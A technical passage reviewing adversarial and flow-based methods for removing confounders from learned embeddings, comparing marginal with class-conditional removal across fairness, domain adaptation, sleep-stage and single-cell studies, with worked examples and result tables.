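The bound is weaker when the embedding is only approximately independent of the group. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence minus the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings. This distance is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that Z falls in any given set of values. For the diagnosis-only embedding, the distance is 0.6 and the bound is zero. Halving the distance to 0.3 raises the minimum average error to 15%.

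These limits apply to every method that reaches marginal independence, whether or not it uses an adversary, so they also apply to dependence penalties. Linear erasure faces a similar conflict.

### Why the damage can stay hidden

At a small λ, the unconditioned adversary may do no harm. In the hospital example, the diagnosis-only embedding is optimal for any λ up to about 1.5, so the encoder removes the scanner's signature and keeps the diagnosis. The adversary can still identify the hospital 80% of the time, because the diagnosis alone allows that accuracy. If the developers mistake this for incomplete removal and raise λ until the accuracy falls to 50%, the encoder will also remove information about the diagnosis.

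The threshold depends on the strength of the association. If 55% of patients at A and 45% at B were ill, the diagnosis-only embedding would remain the best up to a λ of about 7.3. A λ that is harmless on one dataset can therefore destroy signal on another. These thresholds assume an optimal adversary and scans that determine the diagnosis, so they illustrate the effect but are not suitable for choosing λ in practice.

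Zhao and Gordon varied the adversary's weight on the Adult dataset, which has about 45,000 records from the 1994 US census. The confounder was gender, and the target was whether a person had an income of at least $50,000, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. The adversary's input was the last hidden layer of a small network. The gap in the last column is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicted a high income.

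| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

At a weight of 0.1, the adversary changed almost nothing. At 5, it removed most of the gap while raising the error by less than one percentage point. The next increase, to 50, reduced the gap by only 0.4 points and raised the error by 3.5 points. Always predicting a low income would be wrong about 24.6% of the time, so at a weight of 50 the classifier lost roughly half of its advantage over that rule.

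The early gains, made with little loss in predicting the target, are compatible with the error bound because the original classifier's errors already added up to 27.5 points, more than the 19.7-point difference in prevalence. The bound therefore allows this classifier to equalise its predictions without making more errors. The bound matters most when the target is easy to predict, so this experiment is a weak test of the theorem. It shows that heavy adversarial training can remove signal unnecessarily, but the table has no measure of variation between runs, and its smallest differences may be noise.

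Xie and colleagues noted that the conflict disappears when the target and the confounder are independent. H(Y|C) then equals H(Y), the difference in prevalence is zero, and neither limit rules out a perfect classifier. Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting the training cases to balance the prevalences during encoder training, which would create this independence artificially.

### When only one group has labels

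Domain adaptation is a harder case, because the training data usually include the target for only one source. Suppose the developers know the diagnoses at A but not at B. Training pushes the error at A towards zero, so if the embedding is marginally independent of the hospital, the errors this independence causes all fall on B. The classifier would be wrong for at least 60% of B's patients, which is worse than tossing a coin.

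Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound for this setting:

e_A + e_B ≥ ½ (d(Y_A, Y_B) − d(Z_A, Z_B))².

Here d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and the bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the embeddings. Perfect alignment makes the second distance zero. With illness rates of 80% and 20%, the right side is then 0.139, a much weaker bound than Zhao and Gordon's 0.6, but the consequence is similar. Once the two sources are aligned, reducing the error on the labelled one eventually raises it on the other. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that try both to align the sources and to reduce the labelled source's error "fundamentally flawed" when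 the label proportions differ.

That verdict applies when training fully succeeds, but alignment can help before then. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained networks with gradient reversal on three collections of digit images whose label proportions differed, using one collection with labels and another without. In all four pairings they plotted, accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the labelled training data kept improving. Overfitting to the labelled collection could produce a similar curve, but the team saw the same pattern with more powerful networks on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires labels for the second collection, which are assumed to be unavailable.

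Missing labels can cause harm even when the proportions match. In a constructed example from the same work, the labelled inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. The unlabelled inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A classifier that predicts positive between −½ and 1½ and negative elsewhere is correct on every input. If an encoder adds 1 to every labelled input and subtracts 1 from every unlabelled one, both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 and no adversary can tell them apart, but the positives of each set lie where the negatives of the other do. At each point, any classifier is then right for one set and wrong for the other, so its error rates on the two sets add up to 100%. The unconditioned adversary doesn't penalise this embedding any more than a good one, because it tests only whether the sets overlap, not whether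 positives are matched with positives. With labels for both sets, the predictor's loss would rule the bad embedding out.

### What happens to cell types that are unevenly spread?

Biologists often align data without target labels. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells, and the results differ between laboratories, techniques and species. Researchers train an autoencoder with an adversary to remove these differences, then use the embedding to identify the cell types present. The cell type is in effect the target, but the training doesn't use it.

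Suppose a cell type makes up 30% of one batch and 10% of another. Marginal independence requires every region of the embedding to hold the same share of both batches. The region that holds the first batch's 30% must therefore also hold 30% of the second batch, and at least two thirds of those second-batch cells belong to other types. The autoencoder's reconstruction loss should discourage such mixing, but the decoder often receives the batch label, as it does in MOBER. It can then, in principle, reconstruct one type from an embedding for the first batch and another type from the same embedding for the second, just as "unclear" and the hospital together give the diagnosis in the hospital example.

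Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects*, looked for this mixing in five pairs of datasets:

| Tissue | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic islets | 263,140 mouse cells | 192,203 human cells |
| Retina | 43,505 cells from organoids (tissue grown in a dish) | 54,491 cells from adult tissue |
| Fat | 28,465 whole cells | 57,599 cell nuclei |
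| Retina atlas | 265,767 whole cells | 1,775,529 cell nuclei |
| Skin | 9,816 mouse cells | 24,100 human cells |

They trained an autoencoder that received the batch label, the same model with an adversary, and GLUE, an established adversarial method. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds, then compared the clusters in each embedding with the published cell types.

In the pancreas data, raising the adversary's weight increasingly merged acinar cells, which make digestive enzymes, with immune cells. At the highest weights, the insulin-producing beta cells merged with them too. GLUE merged delta, acinar and immune cells in the pancreas, two kinds of supporting cell in the retina, and fat cells with their precursors. The autoencoder without an adversary easily separated all of these cell types. GLUE merged them even though it tries to prevent this by giving less weight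 to cells from unbalanced populations. It identifies those cells in a preliminary round of alignment, and errors in that round may carry over into the second.

GLUE also had the best overall score for batch correction. That score measures how thoroughly the two systems mix in each cell's neighbourhood, so merging unrelated cell types can raise it. A developer who relied on it alone would have chosen the method that was erasing the distinctions between cell types. Similarly, a developer who increased λ until the adversary performed no better than chance would set it too high.

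The skin data provide the most direct evidence that imbalance causes the damage. They include healthy and diseased samples from both humans and mice, and a good embedding should place diseased human fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) nearer to diseased mouse fibroblasts than to healthy ones. On the full data, GLUE did this better than any other method. Hrovatin and colleagues then removed the diseased human samples and trained again. GLUE was no longer the best method and mixed diseased mouse cells with healthy human ones, and every setting they tried showed a substantial shift. The data and the method were otherwise the same, so the missing group is the most likely explanation, although removing it also left fewer human cells to train on.

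Their own alternative, sysVI, replaces the adversary with a cycle-consistency loss. The model encodes a mouse cell, decodes it as if it were human, encodes the result, and penalises the distance between the two embeddings. Each cell is compared only with its own translated version, so the method does not force the overall distributions to match, and the proportions of cell types can differ. In the retina data, sysVI kept a distinct group of cells from the fovea separate, while GLUE merged them with cells from organoids, which had no such group. In the unbalanced skin data, sysVI also mixed diseased and healthy cells, though less than GLUE did, particularly when the team replaced the unusually high weight that automatic tuning had selected. The comparison comes from sysVI's developers and rests on three runs per setting, but the merging appeared in several tissues, and in their own adversarial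 model as well as in GLUE.

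## How is an adversary conditioned on the target?

The most direct way to condition an adversary is to give it the true target Y together with the embedding Z. It outputs a probability r(c|z,y), and by the same argument as before, the best adversary has a loss of H(C|Z,Y) instead of H(C|Z). This loss equals H(C|Y) − I(Z;C|Y). H(C|Y) depends only on the data, so the encoder can raise the loss only by reducing the within-class leakage, I(Z;C|Y). Removing information about the target from Z doesn't raise the loss, because the adversary is given the target anyway.

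In the two-hospital example, H(C|Y) is 0.722 bits and, as before, each scan determines both the diagnosis and the hospital. The table gives the value of the conditioned objective, H(Y|Z) − λH(C|Z,Y), for four embeddings, where lower is better.

| What Z contains | Uncertainty about the diagnosis (bits) | Best conditioned adversary's loss (bits) | Score | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
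| Diagnosis and hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis only | 0 | 0.722 | −0.722λ | −0.72 | −3.61 |
| "Ill", "healthy" or "unclear" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.4λ | 0.20 | −1.40 |
| Nothing (constant) | 1 | 0.722 | 1 − 0.722λ | 0.28 | −2.61 |

The diagnosis-only embedding has the best possible value in both columns, so it has the best score at every positive λ. The objective still penalises an embedding that also identifies the hospital. The three-valued embedding beat the diagnosis-only one under the unconditioned objective once λ exceeded about 2.2. It now does worse on both terms, because "unclear" and the diagnosis together identify the hospital.

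Conditioning also changes the adversary loss that indicates success. A conditioned adversary can predict the hospital correctly 80% of the time from the diagnosis alone, without learning anything from Z, so developers should compare its loss with 0.722 bits, the loss of an adversary that receives only the diagnosis.

### Equal error rates, unequal positive rates

If the conditioned adversary reaches its maximum loss, Z is independent of C given Y. Any prediction Ŷ computed from Z alone is then independent of C given Y as well:

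P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, C = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, C = B) for every y.

For y = 1, the equation means that the classifier finds the same proportion of ill patients at both hospitals. For y = 0, it means that the classifier wrongly flags the same proportion of healthy patients at both. Fairness researchers call this condition equalized odds. Equality of opportunity is a weaker version that covers only one class.

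The classifier does not have to call the same proportion of patients ill at each hospital. If it finds 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, it calls 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of patients ill at A and 26% at B. In general, the difference is

(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × difference in prevalence,

which is zero only if the hospitals have the same prevalence or the classifier is useless. Parikh and colleagues state both results, the guarantee of equalized odds and its conflict with equal positive rates, for embeddings in general.

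Overall error rates can also differ. A classifier that misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones is wrong for 12% of patients at A and 18% at B, because a larger share of B's patients are healthy.

### The true label as an extra input

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary the true label and the predictor's output, such as its estimated probability of illness. They proved that if this adversary cannot achieve a loss below H(C|Y), the predictor satisfies equalized odds. The guarantee covers only that predictor, because the adversary does not receive the embedding. The embedding may still contain information about the hospital, which another classifier could use.

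They also changed the training step. With W for the predictor's weights, L_Y for its loss and L_C for the adversary's, the predictor follows

∇L_Y − proj(∇L_Y) − α∇L_C,

where all gradients are with respect to W, proj(∇L_Y) is the part of ∇L_Y that lies along ∇L_C, and α plays the role of λ. Suppose there are two weights, ∇L_Y = (1, 2), ∇L_C = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the middle term, the update direction is (0.5, 2). Gradient descent subtracts this from the weights, which lowers the adversary's loss as well as the predictor's and so helps the adversary. With the middle term, the direction is (−0.5, 2), and a small step lowers the predictor's loss while raising the adversary's.

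The experiment used the Adult census data, again with gender as the confounder and high income as the target. The predictor was a logistic regression, and the adversary was nearly as simple, but it could weight the predictor's output differently for people with high and low incomes. At first, training often ended closer to equal positive rates than to equalized odds. Raising α gradually, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, helped. The last row of the table is calculated from the counts that Zhang and colleagues report for their test set.

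| | Women, without adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, without adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False-negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Predicted to have a high income | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The remaining differences in error rates between men and women were not statistically significant. The gap in positive predictions fell from 17 to 10 points but did not close, as expected when more men than women have high incomes. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The error rates became more equal partly because the classifier wrongly predicted high incomes for more women and missed more high-earning men.

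*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) still uses this design as a baseline, under the name FR-Train, along with a variant that gives the adversary a different task. The variant's adversary receives the label, the embedding or prediction, and either the real value of C or a dummy value, and it predicts whether that value is real instead of predicting C. If the dummy values follow the proportions of C within each class, the adversary can do no better than chance exactly when the embedding or prediction is independent of C given Y.

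### Equal weight for every combination of label and group

An average over all patients gives most weight to the largest groups. Among the ill patients in the hospital example, 400 come from A and 100 from B, so an adversary does fairly well by always answering A. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, avoided this by averaging the adversary's results separately within each combination of label and group. Their adversary receives the embedding and the label, and for guesses of A or B its objective is

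J = Σ over y of [P(guesses A | A, y) + P(guesses B | B, y) − 1].

An adversary that always answers A now scores 0, because it is right for all of A's patients and none of B's. The best adversary's J is 0 if the embedding is independent of the hospital given the target, and 2 if the embedding identifies the hospital, regardless of how many patients each hospital contributed.

The best J also limits how much the error rates of any classifier on the embedding can differ between A and B. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of healthy patients at A and 20% at B, and misses 10% of ill patients at A and 25% at B. The gaps are 0.10 for healthy patients and 0.15 for ill patients, which add up to 0.25. An adversary can use this classifier's predictions to guess where a patient is from. For a healthy patient, it guesses A if the classifier predicts "ill" and B otherwise, which contributes 0.30 +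 0.80 − 1 = 0.10 to J. For an ill patient, it guesses B if the classifier predicts "healthy" and A otherwise, which contributes 0.90 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.15. This adversary has a J of 0.25, so the best J is at least 0.25. By the same argument, if the best J is 0.05, no classifier that uses only this embedding can have gaps that add up to more than 0.05.

This bound holds for classifiers that other people train later. Madras and colleagues designed the method for this purpose, imagining a data owner who sells embeddings to buyers with unknown aims. As with the log loss, the bound requires the best possible adversary, and they acknowledge that their averaged loss can be hard to optimise with gradients.

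They trained encoders on the Adult data with one of three objectives: equal positive rates, equalized odds or equality of opportunity. When they required small gaps between groups, the objective that matched the fairness measure generally gave the highest accuracy. The results were uneven when larger gaps were allowed, which they attribute to unstable training.

A second experiment tested whether the embedding could be reused for new targets, using health records from more than 60,000 patients. The confounder was whether a patient was over 70, and the adversary was given a label based on the Charlson index, an estimate of the risk of death from a patient's illnesses. The team then froze the encoder and trained new classifiers to predict insurance claims for ten medical conditions. The gaps in error rates between the age groups were about 20% smaller on average than for classifiers trained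 directly on the original data, with a small loss of accuracy. The embedding gave the smallest gaps of the five methods on seven of the ten conditions. An adversary given only the predictor's output and the label, as in the design of Zhang and colleagues, did not produce similar gains. The improvement is an empirical result that the guarantee does not cover, because independence given the Charlson label does not imply independence given a different diagnosis.

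### One adversary per class, or one class only

When the target has only a few values, developers can also train a separate adversary on each class. Each adversary learns to identify the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis, and the encoder trains against all of them. This is equivalent to giving the label to one sufficiently flexible adversary, but a single network that receives the label as one of several hundred inputs may take longer to learn that the embeddings encode the hospital differently for ill and healthy patients.

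Separate adversaries for each class have less data each, which matters most for rare classes. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) therefore combines a shared layer with one additional layer per class. For a case in class j, the adversary adds the outputs of the shared layer and layer j, then predicts the confounder from the sum. The shared layer can learn from every case, while the additional layers capture what is specific to each class.

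Han and colleagues tested this on two text datasets. One contained tweets in African American or Standard American English, with sentiment as the target. The other contained biographies, with 28 professions as the target and a combination of gender and economic status as the confounder. The fairness score is 100 minus the average gap in true-positive rates. For each method, they chose the fairest model whose accuracy on development data had fallen by no more than 5%, and they averaged the results over five runs.

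| | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Unconditioned adversary | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Conditioned adversary | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

Conditioning the adversary improved all four numbers, but these gains were much smaller than the fairness gains from adding an adversary. On the tweets, conditioning also made training more reliable, reducing the standard deviation of accuracy between runs from 10.1 points to 0.5. On the biographies, accuracy varied between runs by two to three points with either adversary, far more than the difference in accuracy between the two.

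A simpler option is to train the adversary on only one class. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a way to achieve equality of opportunity, and the medical-imaging network CF-Net does it with healthy participants. Every case then has the same label, so the adversary doesn't need the label as an input. The formal guarantee covers only that class. An embedding with the values "healthy", "ill at A" and "ill at B" would pass a test on healthy patients but distinguish A from B among ill patients. One-class training can still remove the confounder from the other class if the confounder affects both classes in the same way. For example, a scanner that brightens every image leaves much the same trace in images of ill and healthy patients.

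### Predicted labels: the sleep-stage system

An adversary can also receive the predicted distribution over labels instead of the true label. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Learning Sleep Stages from Radio Signals* to monitor sleep without attaching sensors to the body. A device in the bedroom transmits a weak radio signal and records its reflections, which change with breathing and heartbeat. The target is the sleep stage in each 30-second window: awake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. The reflections also depend on the person, the furniture and the distance to the bed, so the confounder is the combination of person and bedroom.

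In the encoder, a network with 24 convolutional layers extracts features from each window, and a recurrent network combines them with the features from earlier in the night. The predictor and the adversary are small two-layer networks. The adversary receives the embedding and the predictor's four probabilities.

The team conditioned the adversary because sleep stages are correlated with individuals, and an encoder cannot remove that correlation without making the stages harder to predict. They used predicted probabilities instead of labels for two reasons. Sleep changes gradually, so a window between light and deep sleep may not fully belong to either, even though its label gives only one stage. Predicted probabilities are also available for recordings without labels.

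Their equilibrium argument begins with an ideal version in which the adversary receives the true probabilities P = p(y|x). For any encoder, two limits hold:

H(Y|Z) ≥ H(Y|X), because Z is computed from X;

H(C|Z,P) ≤ H(C|P), because an extra input cannot make the best adversary worse.

The objective, H(Y|Z) − λH(C|Z,P), therefore cannot fall below H(Y|X) − λH(C|P). An encoder that outputs P reaches both limits at once, so every optimal encoder must reach both for any positive λ. An optimal encoder's output keeps all the information in X about the sleep stage and contains no information about the person or bedroom beyond what is in P.

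This guarantee does not imply equalized odds. Suppose each scan in the hospital example reveals only which hospital it came from and whether the lung has a shadow, and that at both hospitals 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients have a shadow. The probability of illness is then 94% with a shadow at A, 6% without one at B, and 50% in the other two cases. An embedding consisting of this probability satisfies both limits above. But a classifier that calls a patient ill when the probability is above 50% detects 80% of ill patients at A and none at B.

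An adversary given the true diagnosis would penalise that embedding, because an ill patient with a predicted probability of 94% must come from hospital A. An embedding that contains only the shadow is independent of the hospital given the diagnosis, and it scores better once λ exceeds about 0.45. But it raises the uncertainty about the diagnosis from 0.54 to 0.72 bits, because it leaves out the hospital, which was useful evidence. Conditioning on the true label therefore adds no uncertainty in the earlier table only because the scans there determine the diagnosis.

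In practice, the true probabilities are unknown, so the adversary receives the predictor's estimates. Training treats these estimates as fixed, so the adversary's gradient doesn't pass back through them. Zhao, Yue and colleagues prove that the ideal solution is also an equilibrium of this practical version, but not that training will find it. After each update of the encoder and predictor, they train the adversary until its loss is no higher than H(C). This prevents the encoder from training against a very weak adversary but doesn't guarantee a strong one, because an adversary can reach H(C) without using its inputs.

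The data covered 100 nights from 25 healthy young people, with more than 90,000 windows. An EEG monitor worn on the head supplied the labels. Each test used a person the model had not trained on. The system classified 79.8% of windows correctly, compared with about 64% for earlier radio-based systems. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70, compared with at most 0.49 for the earlier systems. The comparison is across different datasets because the earlier systems' data and code were not public.

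It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the adversary. Without the recurrent network, accuracy fell by 12.8%, so the architecture accounts for much of it. Adding the adversary lowered the loss on test data and made embeddings from different sources overlap in a two-dimensional plot. Windows between light and deep sleep formed their own group, which also overlapped across sources. The team reported no comparison with an unconditioned adversary.

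*Using Legacy Polysomnography Data to Train a Radar System to Quantify Sleep* (Yin, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) combined sleep-laboratory recordings from 1,662 people with radar recordings from 47 older adults. Deep sleep made up about 11% of sleep in the first group and 20 to 26% in the second, so full marginal alignment would have mixed stages. The system used an unconditioned adversary and a separate loss that pulled together embeddings of the same stage and pushed apart those of different stages. Its accuracy on radar data was 79.5%, compared with 71.1% when trained on the same pooled data without domain adaptation and 75.0% when trained on radar data alone. These results do not separate the effect of the adversary from that of the added loss.

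### Multiplying features by predictions

In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) also used predictions, because the second source in their setting had no labels. Their conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) multiplies each number in the embedding by each predicted probability and gives the adversary the products. If the embedding is (2, 5) and the probabilities for ill and healthy are 0.9 and 0.1, the adversary receives 1.8, 4.5, 0.2 and 0.5.

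When predictions are certain, the embedding appears in the positions for the predicted class and every other position is zero. A linear adversary then has separate weights for each class, much as if there were one adversary per class. If the embedding and predictions are instead placed side by side, all classes share the same embedding weights. Suppose the embedding is a single number that is 1 for ill patients from hospital B and healthy patients from hospital A, and −1 for everyone else. A linear adversary cannot determine the hospital from this number and the diagnosis side by side. It can do so from their products, because a weight of −1 for ill and 1 for healthy gives every patient from A a positive score and every patient from B a negative score. A deeper adversary could learn to multiply them, but the side-by-side version was unsuccessful in two tests on office images.

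With 31 classes, an embedding of 256 numbers gives 7,936 products. When there are more than 4,096, Long and colleagues use a fixed random projection to approximate them with fewer numbers. They also offer a version that gives more weight to cases with confident predictions, since uncertain predictions may condition the adversary on the wrong class. The weight is 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction in natural units. It is 2 for a certain prediction and 1.5 for one split evenly between two classes.

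CDAN classified more images from the unlabelled source correctly than DANN, the unconditioned method with gradient reversal. Both used the same base network.

| | DANN | CDAN | CDAN with confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 (31 types of office object) | 82.2% | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| ImageCLEF-DA (12 classes) | 85.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Office-Home (65 classes) | 57.6% | 63.8% | 65.8% |

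In theory, however, there should be no difference. As Bouvier and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, the predictions are computed from the embedding, so an adversary with unlimited capacity could work them out for itself. The products add no information, and

H(C|Z,Ŷ) = H(C|Z).

The best CDAN adversary therefore has the same loss as the best unconditioned one. At the ideal optimum, CDAN's objective is marginal independence, which does not guarantee equalized odds. The best losses are also equal in the practical sleep-stage system, but there the encoder's update treats the predictions as fixed. If the adversary gets all its sleep-stage information from the predictions, removing that information from Z does not benefit the encoder. The published CDAN objective does not treat the predictions as fixed, so the encoder and classifier both train against the adversary.

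Real adversaries have limited capacity and training time, and the products may help them find class-specific differences sooner. Bouvier and colleagues tested this under strong imbalance by making half the classes in one source of Office-31 five times as common. DANN's average accuracy fell to 67.8%, below the 78.3% of a network without adaptation, while CDAN reached about 81.6%. They also removed most of the 0s to 5s from a labelled collection of handwritten digits and tested on another collection. With 10% of those digits left, CDAN scored 69.7% and DANN 51.0%, but with 5% left, CDAN lost its advantage, scoring 32.0% to DANN's 34.5%.

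CDAN is still in use. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recordings made with different devices.

### Continuous variables and missing labels

The adversary can take a continuous target, such as a severity score, as a numeric input. Designs with one cell or adversary per class need the target in bins, and wide bins condition on it only partly. If hospital A's patients are more severely ill than hospital B's within a bin, severity still helps the adversary identify the hospital, so training still pushes the encoder to remove severity information.

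For a continuous confounder such as age, the adversary usually minimises squared error, which weakens the guarantee. If Z does not improve the predictions of even the best such adversary, then the average age for a given target value does not depend on Z, but the spread of ages still may. Zhang and colleagues note that an adversary restricted to linear functions can rule out only a linear relationship.

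An adversary conditioned on the true target can train only on cases with target labels, while one conditioned on predictions can use every case. But predictions are a poor substitute when one source has no labels. In the earlier example where the positives of one source overlap with the negatives of the other, the classifier gives both the same prediction, so CDAN's adversary cannot detect the mismatch either. Confounder labels can also be missing. Only 28% of the biographies had both gender and economic status, so Han and colleagues trained the encoder and predictor on all the biographies and the adversary on the labelled ones.

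These designs need the true target only during training. Afterward, developers discard the adversary and run the encoder and predictor on new inputs. The confounder is usually unnecessary then too, except when the encoder takes it as an input, as in the experiments of Madras and colleagues.

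## What do direct comparisons of marginal and conditional removal show?

In theory, conditioning should matter most when the target and the confounder are strongly associated. Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and on two diagnoses from CheXpert, a collection of chest radiographs. The confounder was sex, race or the racial composition of a community. In the tabular data, they varied the association by making the target equally prevalent in both groups or by deleting 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group that had fewer.

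One of the tabular datasets is a Dutch census, where the target is a high-level occupation and the confounder is sex. In the original data, 33% of women and 63% of men have such an occupation. Deleting half of the women who have one changes these rates to 20% and 62%. This gives the following results, averaged over three training runs.

| Dutch census | Untreated | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
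| AUROC for the target | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Best probe for sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Best within-class probe for sex | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

These results come from normalising flows, not adversaries. Training a flow directly reduces the difference between the groups' distributions, either overall or within each class, so the comparison of marginal and conditional removal does not depend on how well an adversary trains.

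A probe can still predict sex from the conditional embedding with an AUROC of 0.68, but the target explains most of that. With a prevalence difference of 0.42, an embedding that predicts the target with an AUROC of 0.89 and has no within-class leakage would give an AUROC of about 0.66 for sex. An ordinary probe can't predict sex from the marginal embedding, but a within-class probe can, and it does slightly better than on the untreated embedding.

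The other datasets show a similar pattern, with exceptions. The table uses the same 50% deletion.

| | AUROC: untreated | AUROC: marginal | AUROC: conditional | Equalized-odds gap: untreated | Gap: marginal | Gap: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
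| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Edema (radiographs) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart (radiographs) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the tabular data, marginal removal lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and conditional removal by at most 0.03. None of the 2,040 evaluations had an error below the bound that applies when two groups receive positive predictions at similar rates. Conditional removal widened the equalized-odds gap only on Communities and Crime, but that dataset has just 400 test cases and its results varied considerably between runs.

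The results for Adult are less certain than the main table suggests. In an appendix that lists the individual runs, the conditional flow's equalized-odds gap on Adult is 0.41 to 0.48, compared with 0.08 in the main table. By those figures, the conditional flow did no better than the marginal flow on Adult. On the Dutch data, the conditional flow's gap is 0.06 to 0.07 in the appendix instead of 0.03, still far below the marginal flow's 0.31.

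The gaps also depend on the threshold for a positive prediction, which Parikh and colleagues chose using validation data. At a threshold of 0.5, the marginal flow's gap on Adult falls from 0.40 to 0.06, because the classifier makes few positive predictions for either group. On the Dutch data, the marginal flow's gap is still 0.22, compared with 0.02 for the conditional flow.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from aligning the whole embedding. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final risk score on the Dutch data, the marginal version's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81, but its equalized-odds gap was still 0.26, compared with 0.02 for the conditional version. Matching only the average score within each class did not reduce the gap, because the rest of the score distribution still differed between men and women.

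### Why was the difference so small on radiographs?

The radiographs had a much weaker association between target and confounder. After the deletion, 20% of the women's test images and 31% of the men's showed edema, a difference of 0.10 instead of 0.42. Marginal removal therefore had less target information to destroy. Removal was also incomplete under both goals, since the best probe for sex still scored about 0.6, down from 0.98.

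Marginal removal even made the error rates more equal, and at a moderate strength it did this better than conditional removal. At a strength of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the equalized-odds gap for edema was 0.02 with the marginal flow and 0.04 with the conditional flow. At 0.95, the marginal flow had the larger gap, 0.05 compared with 0.02. The results for an enlarged heart followed the same pattern.

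The gap in positive predictions suggests why. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 typically has a true-positive rate about 0.5 higher than its false-positive rate. If it satisfied equalized odds, its positive prediction rates for men and women would differ by about 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. The untreated network's gap was 0.15, so reducing it at first also made the error rates more equal. The marginal flow reduced the gap to 0.07 at moderate strength and to 0.01 at high strength, well below 0.05. The conditional flow ended at 0.05. On data like these, a weak push towards marginal independence can be useful even though full independence is the wrong goal.

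### What happens when prevalence changes after training?

Parikh and colleagues also trained flows on data with equal prevalences and evaluated them, without retraining, on data with increasingly unequal prevalences. The rates of positive predictions were nearly equal at first, with gaps of 0.02 for the marginal flow and 0.01 for the conditional one. At the most unequal prevalences, these gaps had grown to 0.19 and 0.32. The conditional flow's equalized-odds gap hardly changed, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

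This agrees with the proof that conditional independence still holds after a change in prevalence, while marginal independence may not. The conditional flow's larger gap in positive predictions is expected because one group now has more positive cases.

The test changed how many people were positive without changing what positive cases look like, as the theory assumes. If a hospital's prevalence rose because it started screening for mild disease, the mix of cases would also change, and error rates might no longer be equal. The difference between the groups in calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, grew for every method, including conditional removal and the untreated network.

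### Adversaries on the same radiographs

Parikh and colleagues first tried adversaries on the radiographs and report those results in an appendix. They used DANN, which is unconditioned, and a class-conditional version, with eight adversary strengths and five training runs.

| | Edema: unconditioned | Edema: conditioned | Enlarged heart: unconditioned | Enlarged heart: conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
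| AUROC for the target | 0.842 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| Probe for sex | 0.950 | 0.952 | 0.947 | 0.944 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.054 | 0.105 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.078 |

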